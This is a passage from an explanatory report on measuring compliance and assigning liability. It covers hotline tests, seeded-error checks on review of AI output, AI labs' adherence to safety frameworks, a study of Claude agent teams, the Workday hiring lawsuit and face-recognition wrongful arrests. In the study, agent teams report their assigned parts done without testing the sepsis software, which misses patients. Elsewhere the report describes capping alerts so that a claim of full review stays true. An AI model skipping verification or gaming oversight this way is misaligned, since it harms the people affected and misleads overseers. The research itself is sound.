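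Other research also suggests that outside pressure helps. In *What Works?* (2016), Natalie Schell-Busey and colleagues combined 58 studies on deterring corporate crime and found the most consistent effect where authorities used several kinds of intervention together. Their review covered government interventions, so it is only indirect evidence about companies' own programs. In *Regulator-required Corporate Compliance Program Audits*, Parker (2003) found that the audits Australian regulators demanded after alleged breaches were useful mainly for making managers review and improve their systems, and less useful as proof that the systems worked.

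### Calling the hotline

In a more direct test for *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Eugene Soltes of Harvard Business School reported four cases of alleged misconduct to the hotlines of nearly 250 firms. At one firm in five, problems such as a disconnected phone line, a bounced email, or a link to the wrong website hindered reporting. Most firms responded promptly once they received a report, according to the online magazine ProMarket.

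All of these firms could have told a prosecutor that they had a hotline, but at about 50 of them an employee might not have been able to use it. Calling the hotlines was enough to find this out, and it didn't require knowing how much misconduct there was at any of the firms.

A working hotline can expose problems even at the top of a company. The D&O Diary's *An Important and Enduring SOX Legacy* (2025) describes how an anonymous tip at Nestlé led to an investigation of the chief executive's relationship with a subordinate, and to the executive's departure in September 2025. Nestlé's hotline handled 3,218 calls and messages in 2024, and the company says it substantiated 20 percent of them. That volume could mean that Nestlé has many problems or that its employees trust the hotline. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, a 2020 study of US public companies,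 supports the second explanation in general. It found that companies with more internal reports had fewer and smaller government fines and fewer material lawsuits.

### Why the question is hard

Researchers can usually count only the violations that somebody detected. Suppose a company has 100 violations a year, of which 10 are detected. It then sets up a good program that prevents half of the violations and detects 40 percent of the rest. The company now has 50 violations, but 20 of them are recorded, so its measured performance looks twice as bad. A program that frightened employees out of reporting might prevent no violations and cut the recorded number to 5.

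A study based on court cases can miss almost all of the concerns people bring to a regulator. In the year to June 2004, Australia's competition regulator received 48,724 complaints and inquiries, investigated 634 and took 20 to court.

Companies also choose their own programs, which can bias the results in either direction. Programs will look better than they are if conscientious managers adopt the best ones, and worse if companies adopt them after a scandal. A company that adopts a program after an exceptionally bad year will probably have a better year next, even if the program has no effect. The cleanest solution would be to introduce a program at randomly chosen branches first and audit all branches in the same way.

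Few companies test whether their compliance programs work, and Garrett and Mitchell think this is rational. A company that tests its program may learn that it wasted its money, and it also creates a document that a plaintiff can use. They call this the "compliance trap." It resembles the problem Arlen identified with strict corporate liability, except that the company avoids investigating its program as well as its employees. Garrett and Mitchell reviewed disclosures by the 100 largest US companies and found that 86 described their compliance programs in some detail and 76 described training, but few reported any systematic attempt to find out whether the program had an effect.

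Regulators, too, sometimes try to withhold evidence about whether compliance programs work. After the engineering company Siemens pleaded guilty to foreign bribery offenses in 2008, two monitors oversaw its new compliance program for four years. When reporters asked for the monitors' reports in 2014, the Justice Department resisted, partly because the reports would give competitors a "free roadmap" to an effective program. Releasing them could presumably have helped other companies improve their own programs. Garrett and Mitchell propose requiring companies to report what they do to test their programs, while barring plaintiffs from using the test data in court. Consumer groups and plaintiffs' lawyers tend to oppose such privileges because companies could also use them to hide wrongdoing.

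### Measuring outcomes

In *Why Compliance Programs Fail*, Chen and Soltes (2018) argue that companies measure activity when they should measure outcomes. Hui Chen was the Justice Department's first compliance consultant and drafted the original 2017 version of its handbook for evaluating programs. The paper's example is Garth Peterson, a Morgan Stanley employee whom prosecutors charged in 2012 over dealings with a government official. Peterson had been through seven compliance training sessions and received 35 reminders about that kind of conduct. The Justice Department declined to prosecute the bank. Peterson later said that employees could dial in to a training call, give their names and hang up.

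A completion measure counts that as a trained employee. Soltes (2018), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Corporate Compliance Programs*, compares using such a measure to rating teachers by the share of final exams that students hand in. To learn whether training works, a company has to test what people know before and after it, and then see whether they break fewer rules. Disciplinary figures also need to show how many employees broke a rule, because punishing five out of five is a very different record from punishing five out of 50. For hotlines, Chen and Soltes recommend test calls like the ones in Soltes's study, along with data on usage, response times and whether employees feel safe calling.

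They would then use regression analysis to separate the effect of training, for example, from everything else that changed. A regression can adjust only for what the company has measured, so it only partly solves the problem of companies choosing their own programs. Companies can also start meeting any published measure just for show. Soltes saw companies treat Chen's list of questions as a manual almost as soon as it came out, although the department had said it was not a checklist.

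The same approach works for human review of AI output, where it can avoid the problem of undetected violations. The firm plants known mistakes, called seeded errors, in some of the drafts and counts how many the reviewers catch. Because the firm knows how many it planted, it knows how many the reviewers missed.

| Purpose | Activity that a firm can count | Outcome that shows whether it works |
|---|---|---|
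| Catching errors | Drafts that a reviewer signed off | Share of seeded errors caught |
| Passing good drafts | Drafts sent back | Share of correct drafts sent back by mistake |
| Training reviewers | Courses completed | Change in the catch rate after training |
| Acting on warnings | Complaints logged | Share of confirmed errors whose cause somebody fixed |

Suppose the valuation firm plants 200 false rent figures and its clerks catch 60 of them, or 30 percent. Chance could easily move that result by about 6 points either way, but the true rate is very likely below the 40 percent at which a $10 check pays for itself. The test costs about $2,000 in clerks' time. If the clerks also catch 15 real errors over the year, the firm can estimate that the drafts contained about 15 ÷ 0.3 = 50 errors, and that 35 of them reached clients.

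This estimate depends on the planted errors being about as hard to spot as the real ones. An absurd rent figure would make the clerks seem better at catching errors than they are. Clerks may also check more carefully if they see errors more often than usual. Planting 200 errors in 100,000 drafts puts one in every 500, which is still four times as common as real errors at the firm. Someone also has to remove every planted error before the report goes out.

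A firm can also use seeded errors to quantify Reason's substitution test. If nearly every clerk catches about 30 percent of them, the one who missed the error in the $50,000 case did what most colleagues would have done. But the firm would need to plant many errors per clerk. If 20 equally good clerks each received 10 planted errors, about three would catch one or none by chance, so their low scores would not justify discipline.

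The number of drafts or alerts that reach a reviewer also matters. Garrett and Mitchell describe how the bank Wachovia set its monitoring software to produce fewer than 100 alerts a month on suspicious transactions, because it didn't have enough staff to review more. A deployer could do the same with software that flags doubtful AI output. It could then truthfully report that staff had reviewed every alert, even if the limit had kept some doubtful output from reaching them. A seeded-error test should therefore include errors that reach a person only if the software flags them.

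### Do AI labs keep to their own frameworks?

The labs that develop the most advanced AI models publish safety frameworks that say which dangerous abilities they will test for and what safeguards they will apply if they find them. These frameworks resemble compliance programs, and publishing one is no better evidence of care than publishing a code of conduct. There is less research on whether labs follow their frameworks than on compliance programs, and outsiders seldom see the records that would show whether they do.

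Some of the evidence comes from the labs themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had fallen short of its own framework in a few instances. For example, it had completed one set of evaluations three days late, and in some tests standard techniques might have improved its models' performance slightly. It judged the risk minimal in each case. The public knows about these small lapses because Anthropic looked for them and published what it found. A lab that never checked would have nothing to report, so a count of admitted breaches would wrongly rank it above Anthropic.

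Outside researchers have to rely on what companies disclose. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored 16 companies on their promises to the US government, which are broader than the frameworks. The average score was a little over half. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, but a company that protects its weights well and publishes nothing about it would also score zero. To check whether a lab had followed its framework, an outsider would need the dates and results of its tests, and a record of who decided to release the model and what they knew at the time.

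### Experiments on teams of AI agents

AI agents are much easier to experiment on than companies. A researcher can give the same job to the same team 30 times, change one feature of how the team is organized, and measure every failure. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, did this with five of Anthropic's Claude models. They compared a single agent with a team of nine copies of the same model, in which a project manager split the work among eight coders.

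One task was to build software that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The goals were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient or less. No design could meet both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis. The software had to treat at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone comes to $1,080 per patient. The agents had to choose between safety and cost, and according to the task description, a missed case would be fatal.

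The teams usually made worse choices than the single agents. With a model called Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate for sepsis was 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's, so it missed about 16 more patients out of 28. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two. A more capable model doesn't always have a larger gap, however. When the task was to build a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five, at 3 points.

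Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of each member of a group to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished software on real data, so they were less likely to discover that it was missing patients. When they did discover it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Across the five models, the single agent scored 24 points higher than the team. The difference fell to about 4 points after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the software, discovered harm and tried to fix it.

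That is good evidence for the explanation, but not proof. The agents' behavior was labeled by another AI model that had access to each run's outcome, although it had to support its labels with quotations. With the news recommender, the same three behaviors consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider the safety of the whole system. Nor did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety. None of these measures closed the gap on the sepsis task, and a group chat closed it only partly. Appointing one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by about 26 percentage points over the ordinary team. Having the project manager write a safety specification before dividing up the work added about 15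 points, apparently by making the coders more cautious, since they tested no more than before. Combining the two added about 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

In the ordinary teams, a coder could complete its assigned part as instructed and the finished software could still miss patients. If a deployer ran such a team and someone was hurt, looking for one careless agent would make little sense, because the problem came largely from how the work was divided. Adding another reviewer might also change very little.

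In 2002, McKendall and colleagues tested every element the sentencing guidelines recommended except the appointment of a specific person to take charge of compliance. That element now looks worth testing, although AI agents are not employees, and what works for a team of them may not work for a company.

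## Pattern-or-practice suits and the Workday hiring case

A court can hold an organization responsible for a pattern of harm without identifying which employee caused each injury. The Supreme Court set out one way to do this in *International Brotherhood of Teamsters v. United States* (1977). The federal government had sued a national trucking company for keeping Black and Hispanic workers out of its long-distance driving jobs. The government pointed out that 8 of the company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames, and it gave more than 40 specific examples of discrimination.

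The government had to prove that discrimination was the company's "regular rather than the unusual practice". Isolated, accidental or sporadic discrimination, such as that of a few biased supervisors, would not have been enough. At this first stage, the government didn't have to show that any particular applicant had lost a job because of race. If it proved the practice, the judge could order the company to change how it hired.

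The second stage dealt with compensation for individuals. Because the court had already found a pattern or practice, it presumed that each unsuccessful minority applicant was a victim of it, and the company had to prove that it had turned that person down for a lawful reason. If the company had rejected someone in 1968 and nobody had kept the file, the company would lose, whereas in an ordinary lawsuit the applicant would probably lose for lack of evidence.

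Under federal law, only the government can bring pattern-or-practice suits, but private plaintiffs can use the same two stages in a class action. The government has a similar power to sue police departments.

*Teamsters* concerned intentional discrimination. Under the theory of disparate impact, an employer can also be liable for a practice that looks neutral but disproportionately excludes a protected group, even unintentionally. The Supreme Court adopted this theory in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). *Resetting Antidiscrimination Law in the Age of AI*, a 2025 chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, sets out the steps. The plaintiff first shows that a practice produces the disparity. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. An employer that shows this can still be liable if it refused a less discriminatory alternative that would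 have met its needs. In age cases the employer has an easier defense, because it needs to show only that the practice was based on a reasonable factor other than age.

Disparate impact theory fits AI cases because plaintiffs don't have to prove a discriminatory motive. A court can examine the hiring process itself, regardless of what the people running it intended.

### How large a gap is suspicious

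Under either theory, plaintiffs usually begin with numbers. Suppose 1,000 applicants over 40 go through a screening process that passes 30 percent of younger applicants. If age made no difference, about 300 of them should pass, but only 240 do. The number would vary somewhat by chance, and the standard deviation measures how much:

√(1,000 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 14.5

The shortfall of 60 is about 4.1 standard deviations. In *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), the Supreme Court treated a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to doubt that an employer's decisions were made without regard to race. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large less than once in 20,000 tries.

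The result depends on the comparison group. The Hazelwood district, in the suburbs of St. Louis, had hired 405 teachers over two years, and 15 of them were Black. In the whole area, including the city, 15.4 percent of teachers were Black. At that rate the district would have hired about 62 Black teachers, and the gap was more than six standard deviations. But the city had been trying to keep its teaching staff half Black, so it may have drawn Black teachers away from the suburbs. Without the city, 5.7 percent of teachers were Black, which lowered the expected number to 23 and the gap to less than two standard deviations. The Court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide which comparison was right.

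The number of applicants matters too. If 24 out of 100 older applicants passed instead of the expected 30, the gap would be only 1.3 standard deviations. With a million applicants, a shortfall of 1,500 from the expected 300,000 would exceed three standard deviations, even though the difference is only 0.15 percentage points. Software that screens applicants for thousands of employers can therefore fail this test because of a disparity too small for anyone to notice. The four-fifths rule, a traditional rule of thumb, is based on the size of the disparity instead, and treats a pass rate below 80 percent of the most successful group's rate as evidence of discrimination. In the first example, 24 percent is exactly 80 percent of 30, so the process narrowly passes despite a gap of 4.1 standard deviations.

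A large gap makes chance an unlikely explanation, but it does not establish the cause. The older applicants might have applied for more competitive jobs, for example, or fewer of them might have had a required certificate.

The gap also doesn't show whose decisions produced it. Suppose 20 recruiters each screened 50 of the 1,000 older applicants. If each passed 12 instead of the expected 15, the total would be 240, but no recruiter's gap would reach one standard deviation, so the problem would be visible only in the total. The total would also be 240 if 16 recruiters passed 15 applicants each and the other four passed nobody. As with the valuation firm's errors, a shortfall spread evenly across recruiters points to the process, while one concentrated among a few points to those recruiters.

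### Many managers or one algorithm

The plaintiffs in *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011) wanted to bring a class action for about 1.5 million women over pay and promotion. They argued that Wal-Mart let local managers decide both largely as they liked, in a company culture that encouraged bias. A class action requires a shared question that can be answered for all members at once, and the Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that these plaintiffs had none.

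Justice Scalia's majority opinion called the managers' discretion "a policy against having uniform employment practices". One manager might have been biased, another might have used a sensible criterion that happened to favor men, and a third might have treated everyone equally, so a gap in national or regional figures could not show that all stores had the same problem. The plaintiffs' sociologist couldn't say whether stereotypes affected 0.5 percent of decisions or 95 percent. The plaintiffs also had about 120 personal accounts, or one for every 12,500 women, while the government in *Teamsters* had about one for every eight people it sought relief for.

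The Court did not decide whether Wal-Mart had discriminated, and the women could still sue individually or in smaller groups. Justice Ginsburg argued in dissent that giving loosely supervised discretion to managers who were mostly men, and who shared a corporate culture, could itself be the common practice. That seems a fair point, since the company decides how closely to supervise its managers. But the majority's rule makes companies that leave their managers alone harder to sue as a whole. The majority said that a biased test used on every applicant, for example, would have been enough.

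*Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* (Kim and Eisler, 2026) argues that a screening algorithm is the kind of identifiable practice that was missing in *Dukes*. The algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, whereas a manager may judge the same resume differently at different times. Researchers can also rerun the algorithm on the same applicants with one detail changed. The paper cites an experiment that had language models evaluate about 361,000 resumes and found consistent racial and gender disparities. A language model's individual answers may vary, but the overall pattern is stable enough to test.

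On this argument, it matters little that nobody fully understands how a large model reaches its answers. Courts can't directly observe a manager's reasoning either, and they developed disparate impact to deal with decisions they could judge only by their results. An employer that can't explain its software may struggle to show that the software's criteria are necessary for the job. A plaintiff can propose a specific alternative, such as removing one feature or retraining the model on different data, and measure whether it reduces the disparity.

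The *Harvard Law Review* chapter reports a more pessimistic view of the same step, that employers may find it easy to show business necessity because a hiring model is built to predict something the employer wants. Which view is right probably depends on what the model predicts. An employer has a good defense if its software accurately predicts job performance, but a much weaker one if the software mostly measures how closely applicants resemble current staff.

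Kim and Eisler attribute the shortage of successful suits to a lack of information. Applicants often don't know that software screened them, and they see only their own results. One exception was a suit against the tutoring company iTutorGroup by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces laws against workplace discrimination. According to the agency, the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. One applicant found out by resubmitting the same application with a later date of birth and getting an interview. The company settled for $365,000 in 2023. Kim and Eisler would let testers do this systematically with invented applicants. They would also require employers to report outcomes by protected group and give regulators a right to audit them.

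### When employers use the same tool differently

*The Class Action Implications of AI-Driven Decisions*, from the consultancy Secretariat, gives three reasons why a shared algorithm may not amount to a common policy. Recruiters may add their own judgment about an applicant's personality or fit. Employers may customize the software or train it on their own hiring records. Developers may keep retraining the algorithm, so nobody may be able to reconstruct the version that scored a particular applicant.

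A suit against a vendor faces a serious problem when employers customize the vendor's tool. Suppose ten employers use the same tool, and each receives 100 applications from people over 40. The tool passes 30 of these applicants at each of seven employers but only 10 at each of the other three, which had trained it on unusually young workforces. The total is again 240 out of 1,000. The vendor built a tool that learns from whatever staff an employer already has, and the three employers supplied the staff records that made it biased. Applicants at the other seven employers may not have been harmed.

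Human review is a weaker objection unless evidence shows that the reviewers change the results. Montgomery (2026) points out in *Assigning Responsibility When AI Discriminates Against Job Applicants* that reviewers see a recommendation but not the reasoning behind it, and that the records then show their approval as a human decision. An employer could test the score's influence on recruiters by hiding it for a randomly chosen half of applications. If recruiters advance much the same kinds of people either way, the software is having little effect. If they advance many fewer older applicants when they can see the score, their formal power to disagree is not a good defense.

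### The claims against Workday

*Mobley v. Workday* is the main test of these arguments. Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer turned him down, one of them in less than an hour.

Those rejections are a reason to investigate, but they prove little by themselves. Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) relays the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications through Workday and more than 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had the same chance of success, about 38 out of 100,000 people who each sent 100 applications would get no offers, even without discrimination.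 The real number would be higher, because some applicants are weaker than others or apply for jobs that are harder to get.

Mobley's case against Workday is a private lawsuit, not a government pattern-or-practice suit. He complained to the EEOC in June 2021, the agency dismissed the complaint in November 2022, and he sued in February 2023, according to *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit* (Mealey's, 2025). The EEOC later filed a brief supporting him, but it is not a party. Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the surviving claims concern disparate impact. So even if Mobley wins, the court will not have found that Workday discriminated on purpose as a regular practice.

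Workday first argued that it was not the employer. But federal employment law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Lin ruled that a software vendor can be one. Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated traditional hiring functions to Workday's tools, including rejecting applicants. Lin contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by age and then refuses to interview the older ones. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because it would have taken no part in the decision.

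### What the 2025 certification decided

In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a preliminary collective action. People have to opt in to a collective action, whereas a class action for damages normally includes everyone in the class who doesn't opt out. The collective covers people aged 40 or over who applied through Workday from September 24, 2020 onward and were "denied employment recommendations". The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) defines this to mean that Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened the application, that the result was not a recommendation to hire, and that the employer received the result or Workday automatically rejected the applicant. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and reports a match such as "strong", "good",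 "fair" or "low". Lin left the parties to work out which scores counted as recommendations.

Workday argued that there was no uniform policy, because employers could turn its AI features on or off and the effects would vary by employer. Lin answered that the collective included only people whose applications the AI had processed. They all shared the question of whether the system had a disparate impact on older applicants, even if some employers gave its scores more weight than others. She compared the situation to a national company whose promotion policy affects some regions more than others.

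Kim and Eisler cite this ruling to support their view that an algorithm is a practice. The support is limited, because Lin found only that Mobley had "substantially alleged" a unified policy. At this stage she applied a lenient standard close to plausibility, and the ruling's only immediate effect was that potential members would receive notice of the case. She expressly left Workday free to present evidence later that its AI does not work in a unified way.

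*Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a February notice from Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, gave people until March 7 to join the suit. More than 15,000 people joined, a tiny share of those who might have been eligible, as Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period.

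### The dispute in late 2026

On June 22, 2026, Lin let claims under California's employment discrimination law go ahead, according to *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026). The plaintiffs had alleged that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, so the law could apply even to applicants in other states. Under that law, Workday would be liable for its own part in the hiring process, whether or not its customers were liable. Lin also allowed one plaintiff's claim that the software used employment gaps such as medical leave as a sign of disability. She dismissed a new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs hadn't asked permission to add it.

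The age claim depends on Lin's ruling that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute, and higher courts may disagree. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that only existing employees can bring such claims. In July 2026 Lin refused to let Workday appeal her ruling immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, so Workday will probably have to wait until the case is over.

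In September the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed those classes on November 10 and asked her to break up the existing age collective. Workday argues that the case involves three different features, built by two companies and trained on different data, which each customer turns on and configures for itself. It says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000 people who joined the collective, and that recruiters at each employer decided whom to reject. Workday is in effect arguing that the plaintiffs have the same problem as the women in *Dukes*, except that the decisions were made by separate employers rather than separate managers.

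Workday also makes an argument about cause. The plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled one of the features and to nearly 500 that hadn't. Workday points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcome from both groups, either a rejection or no reply. This is weak evidence, because most applicants get a rejection or no reply from most employers anyway. Comparing pass rates would be better. Suppose older applicants pass at 24 percent and younger ones at 30 percent where the features are on. If the rates are the same where the features are off, the software is probably not causing the gap. If older applicants pass at 29 percent there and younger ones still at 30 percent, it probably is, unless the employers that turned the features on were already less willing to hire older people.

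Nobody seems to have made that comparison. According to Workday, the data the parties exchanged don't include applicants' ages, and the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age and declined to give an opinion on causation. In 2025 Lin suggested using graduation years as a substitute. Without some measure of age, the plaintiffs can't even do the Hazelwood calculation for the age claim.

The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. If Workday wins, each of the 15,000 would have to sue separately, and few would find that worth the cost. If it loses, the plaintiffs would still have to prove that the software caused a disparity, which no court has yet found.

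### After the federal retreat

Government lawyers are unlikely to bring a similar case soon. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that President Trump signed an order on April 23, 2025, directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement. A Justice Department legal opinion of June 9, 2026 questioned whether disparate impact claims under Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination, are constitutional. Kim and Eisler read the opinion as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims, though a later administration could reverse it.

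The constitutional doubt goes back to *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates qualified at about twice the rate of Black and Hispanic candidates. The Supreme Court held that this was unlawful racial discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. An employer that finds a racial gap in its software's scores could face a similar dilemma, since rejected applicants may sue if it leaves the software alone and other applicants may sue if it adjusts the scores by race. Employers therefore have another reason not to test their software, besides the risk of creating evidence for plaintiffs.

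Neither the order nor the opinion repeals Title VII or binds the courts, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims. But they lose an agency that could investigate and demand records before going to court, and could act for applicants who didn't know that software had rejected them. The EEOC can still sue over intentional discrimination, which would cover a case like iTutorGroup's, where someone wrote the age limits into the program. It would find it much harder to sue over software that learned from old hiring records to prefer younger applicants.

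Some states have gone in the opposite direction. Illinois makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups, as Kim and Eisler note. Since October 1, 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to a discrimination claim, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). The Connecticut rule should stop employers from blaming the software they chose, but it doesn't settle how much blame belongs to the vendor.

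New York City requires employers to have an independent auditor check automated hiring tools for bias each year and to publish a summary of the results. Mills puts the penalties at up to $1,500 a day per violation. These audits could supply some of the outcome data that Kim and Eisler say plaintiffs lack, but they compare results only by sex, race and ethnicity, so they would not provide the age figures missing in Mobley's case.

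## Wrongful arrests after face recognition

A wrongly arrested person can usually find out who made the decision and on what evidence, unlike most rejected job applicants. US law lets that person sue the officer and sometimes the city, but the two claims require different proof.

The best-documented case began on October 2, 2018, when a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Security cameras filmed him from above, in poor light, with a baseball cap shading his face. Five months later, a detective had the Michigan State Police run a face recognition search on a still from the video. Such software turns each face into a numerical code, compares it with the codes of photos in a database, and lists the closest matches. The state police named Robert Williams, a Black man from a Detroit suburb, as an "investigative lead".

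The *First Amended Complaint* (2023), which the American Civil Liberties Union and others filed for Williams, is the main source for what happened next. Its claims are allegations, though police officials publicly conceded many of them. A second detective, Donald Bussa, took over the case. Shinola didn't want its employees to have to appear in court, so Bussa showed six photos to a security contractor who had not been in the store and had only watched the video. The contractor, who already knew that the software had found a match, compared the photos with a still from the video while Bussa stood a few feet away, and picked Williams. Bussa's warrant request reported the identification and a face recognition "hit", but did not mention that the contractor was not an eyewitness. A magistrate approved the warrant in August 2019.

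On January 9, 2020, police arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters. The next day, detectives showed him the still. He held it beside his face, and they realized he was a different man. They said they had no authority to release him, so he stayed in custody for about eight more hours, about 30 in total. Prosecutors dropped the charge two weeks later, and Williams sued in April 2021.

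### The software, the detective and the department

The software's mistake was predictable, given the picture. James Craig, Detroit's police chief at the time, estimated that face recognition used alone would misidentify people 96 percent of the time. A tool that is right once in 25 tries can still be useful if somebody checks its suggestions, and the state police warned in capitals in their report that the match was not probable cause to arrest. Another clue that the match was wrong was that the software had matched Williams's expired driver's license photo but not the newer one the state had on file.

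Bussa turned this weak lead into what looked like an identification by a witness. He never checked where Williams was during the theft, when Williams was driving home from work. Bussa also suspected the same thief of stealing from other stores, and the police had a license plate from those thefts that wasn't linked to Williams. Craig called it "clearly sloppy, sloppy investigative work".

The department also contributed to Williams's wrongful arrest. It had no policy on face recognition when the first detective requested the search. According to the complaint, it gave new detectives no formal training from at least 2017 to 2020, and officers confirmed that they had read a new policy by checking a box. The supervisor who approved Bussa's request was a timekeeping sergeant with no investigative experience, and officers in that precinct customarily asked such a person when nobody else was available.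 In September 2019 the department limited face recognition to violent crimes and home invasions, which would have ruled out the Shinola search. But it did not review existing warrants, so its officers still arrested Williams because of that search more than three months later.

Reason's substitution test gives a mixed result here. Another untrained detective might well have relied on the match, and a colleague of Bussa's ran the lineup with him. But a detective doesn't need special training to realize that a magistrate would want to know whether the person viewing the lineup had seen the theft.

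### Suing the officer

A federal statute, Section 1983, lets people sue officials who violate their constitutional rights. The Fourth Amendment requires probable cause for an arrest, and a magistrate's warrant usually protects the officer who obtained it. To overcome that protection, the person arrested has to show that the officer misled the magistrate knowingly or recklessly, and that an honest request would not have established probable cause. An officer who was merely negligent can therefore still win the case.

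The officer may also have qualified immunity. This defense protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a right that was clearly established at the time. A right usually counts as clearly established only if an earlier case had similar facts.

Williams had a fairly strong claim under both rules. Bussa knew that the contractor had not witnessed the theft, and courts had forbidden officers to mislead magistrates long before police used face recognition. Without the contractor's identification, the request would have had little evidence beyond the match. But the case settled before any court ruled on the claim.

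Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff in February 2023, and she later sued a detective and lost. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), a gas station camera had filmed a woman who was one of the suspects in a carjacking. A face recognition search returned 73 candidates. An investigator narrowed them down to Woodruff, and a second analyst and a manager agreed. The victim then picked Woodruff from a lineup that used a photo of her taken eight years earlier, and a police captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved the warrant. When the detective saw that Woodruff was eight months pregnant, the detective realized she could not be the woman in the video. The detective told a superior and tried to reach the prosecutor, but felt unable to disregard a valid warrant.

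Judge Judith Levy found the arrest "troubling for many reasons" but ruled for the detective. A police record showed that Woodruff had a tattoo on her upper right arm, and the detective had seen none on the woman in the video. Levy wrote that leaving this out of the warrant request may have been negligent, but that Woodruff hadn't shown it was deliberate or reckless. She also found that the detective had no duty to keep investigating without knowing of evidence that pointed to Woodruff's innocence. Levy did not decide whether the software had tainted the lineup, because Woodruff's lawyer had declined to argue it. She added that the detective would probably have had qualified immunity anyway, since nobody had cited a similar earlier case. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Detroit had offered to settle before the ruling and that Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal.

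A case of the kind Levy was looking for may now be emerging. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's suit against a Florence city detective. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on an AI's uncorroborated conclusion, and denied the detective qualified immunity at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing. Osorio's complaint says that department policy allowed matches to be used only as leads, so on his account the detective broke a rule that Detroit's detectives did not yet have in March 2019. One trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts, but it will make it harder for officers to claim they had no warning.

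### Suing the city

A city cannot claim qualified immunity, but a plaintiff has to prove more to hold it liable. In *Monell v. Department of Social Services* (1978), the Supreme Court held that cities are not vicariously liable under Section 1983. If a store's own guard had wrongfully detained Williams, the store would probably have had to pay damages, but Detroit would have to pay for a violation by Bussa only if the city's own policy or custom had caused it. A custom is a practice so widespread and settled that it works like an official policy.

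When an officer loses a lawsuit, the city often pays. The law professor Joanna Schwartz found in *Police Indemnification* (2014) that governments paid about 99.98 percent of the money that plaintiffs recovered in misconduct cases involving the large police departments she studied. The legal distinction between the officer's liability and the city's therefore affects whether victims recover anything, and what a court examines, more than it affects who pays.

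Plaintiffs often rely on claims of poor training because no police department has a written policy of misleading magistrates. *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) allows such claims only if the lack of training shows deliberate indifference to people's rights and caused the injury. It isn't enough that one officer was badly trained, or that better training would have prevented the mistake.

A plaintiff normally proves indifference by showing that the city knew of similar violations and did nothing. *Connick v. Thompson* (2011) shows how hard this is. John Thompson spent 18 years in prison, 14 of them on death row, after New Orleans prosecutors withheld a crime lab report that would have helped clear him. In the previous ten years, courts had overturned four convictions because prosecutors in the same office had withheld evidence. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that those cases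 had not given the office notice that it needed different training, since none involved a lab report or other scientific evidence. The Court set no minimum number of earlier violations, but it said that violations after the one at issue don't count.

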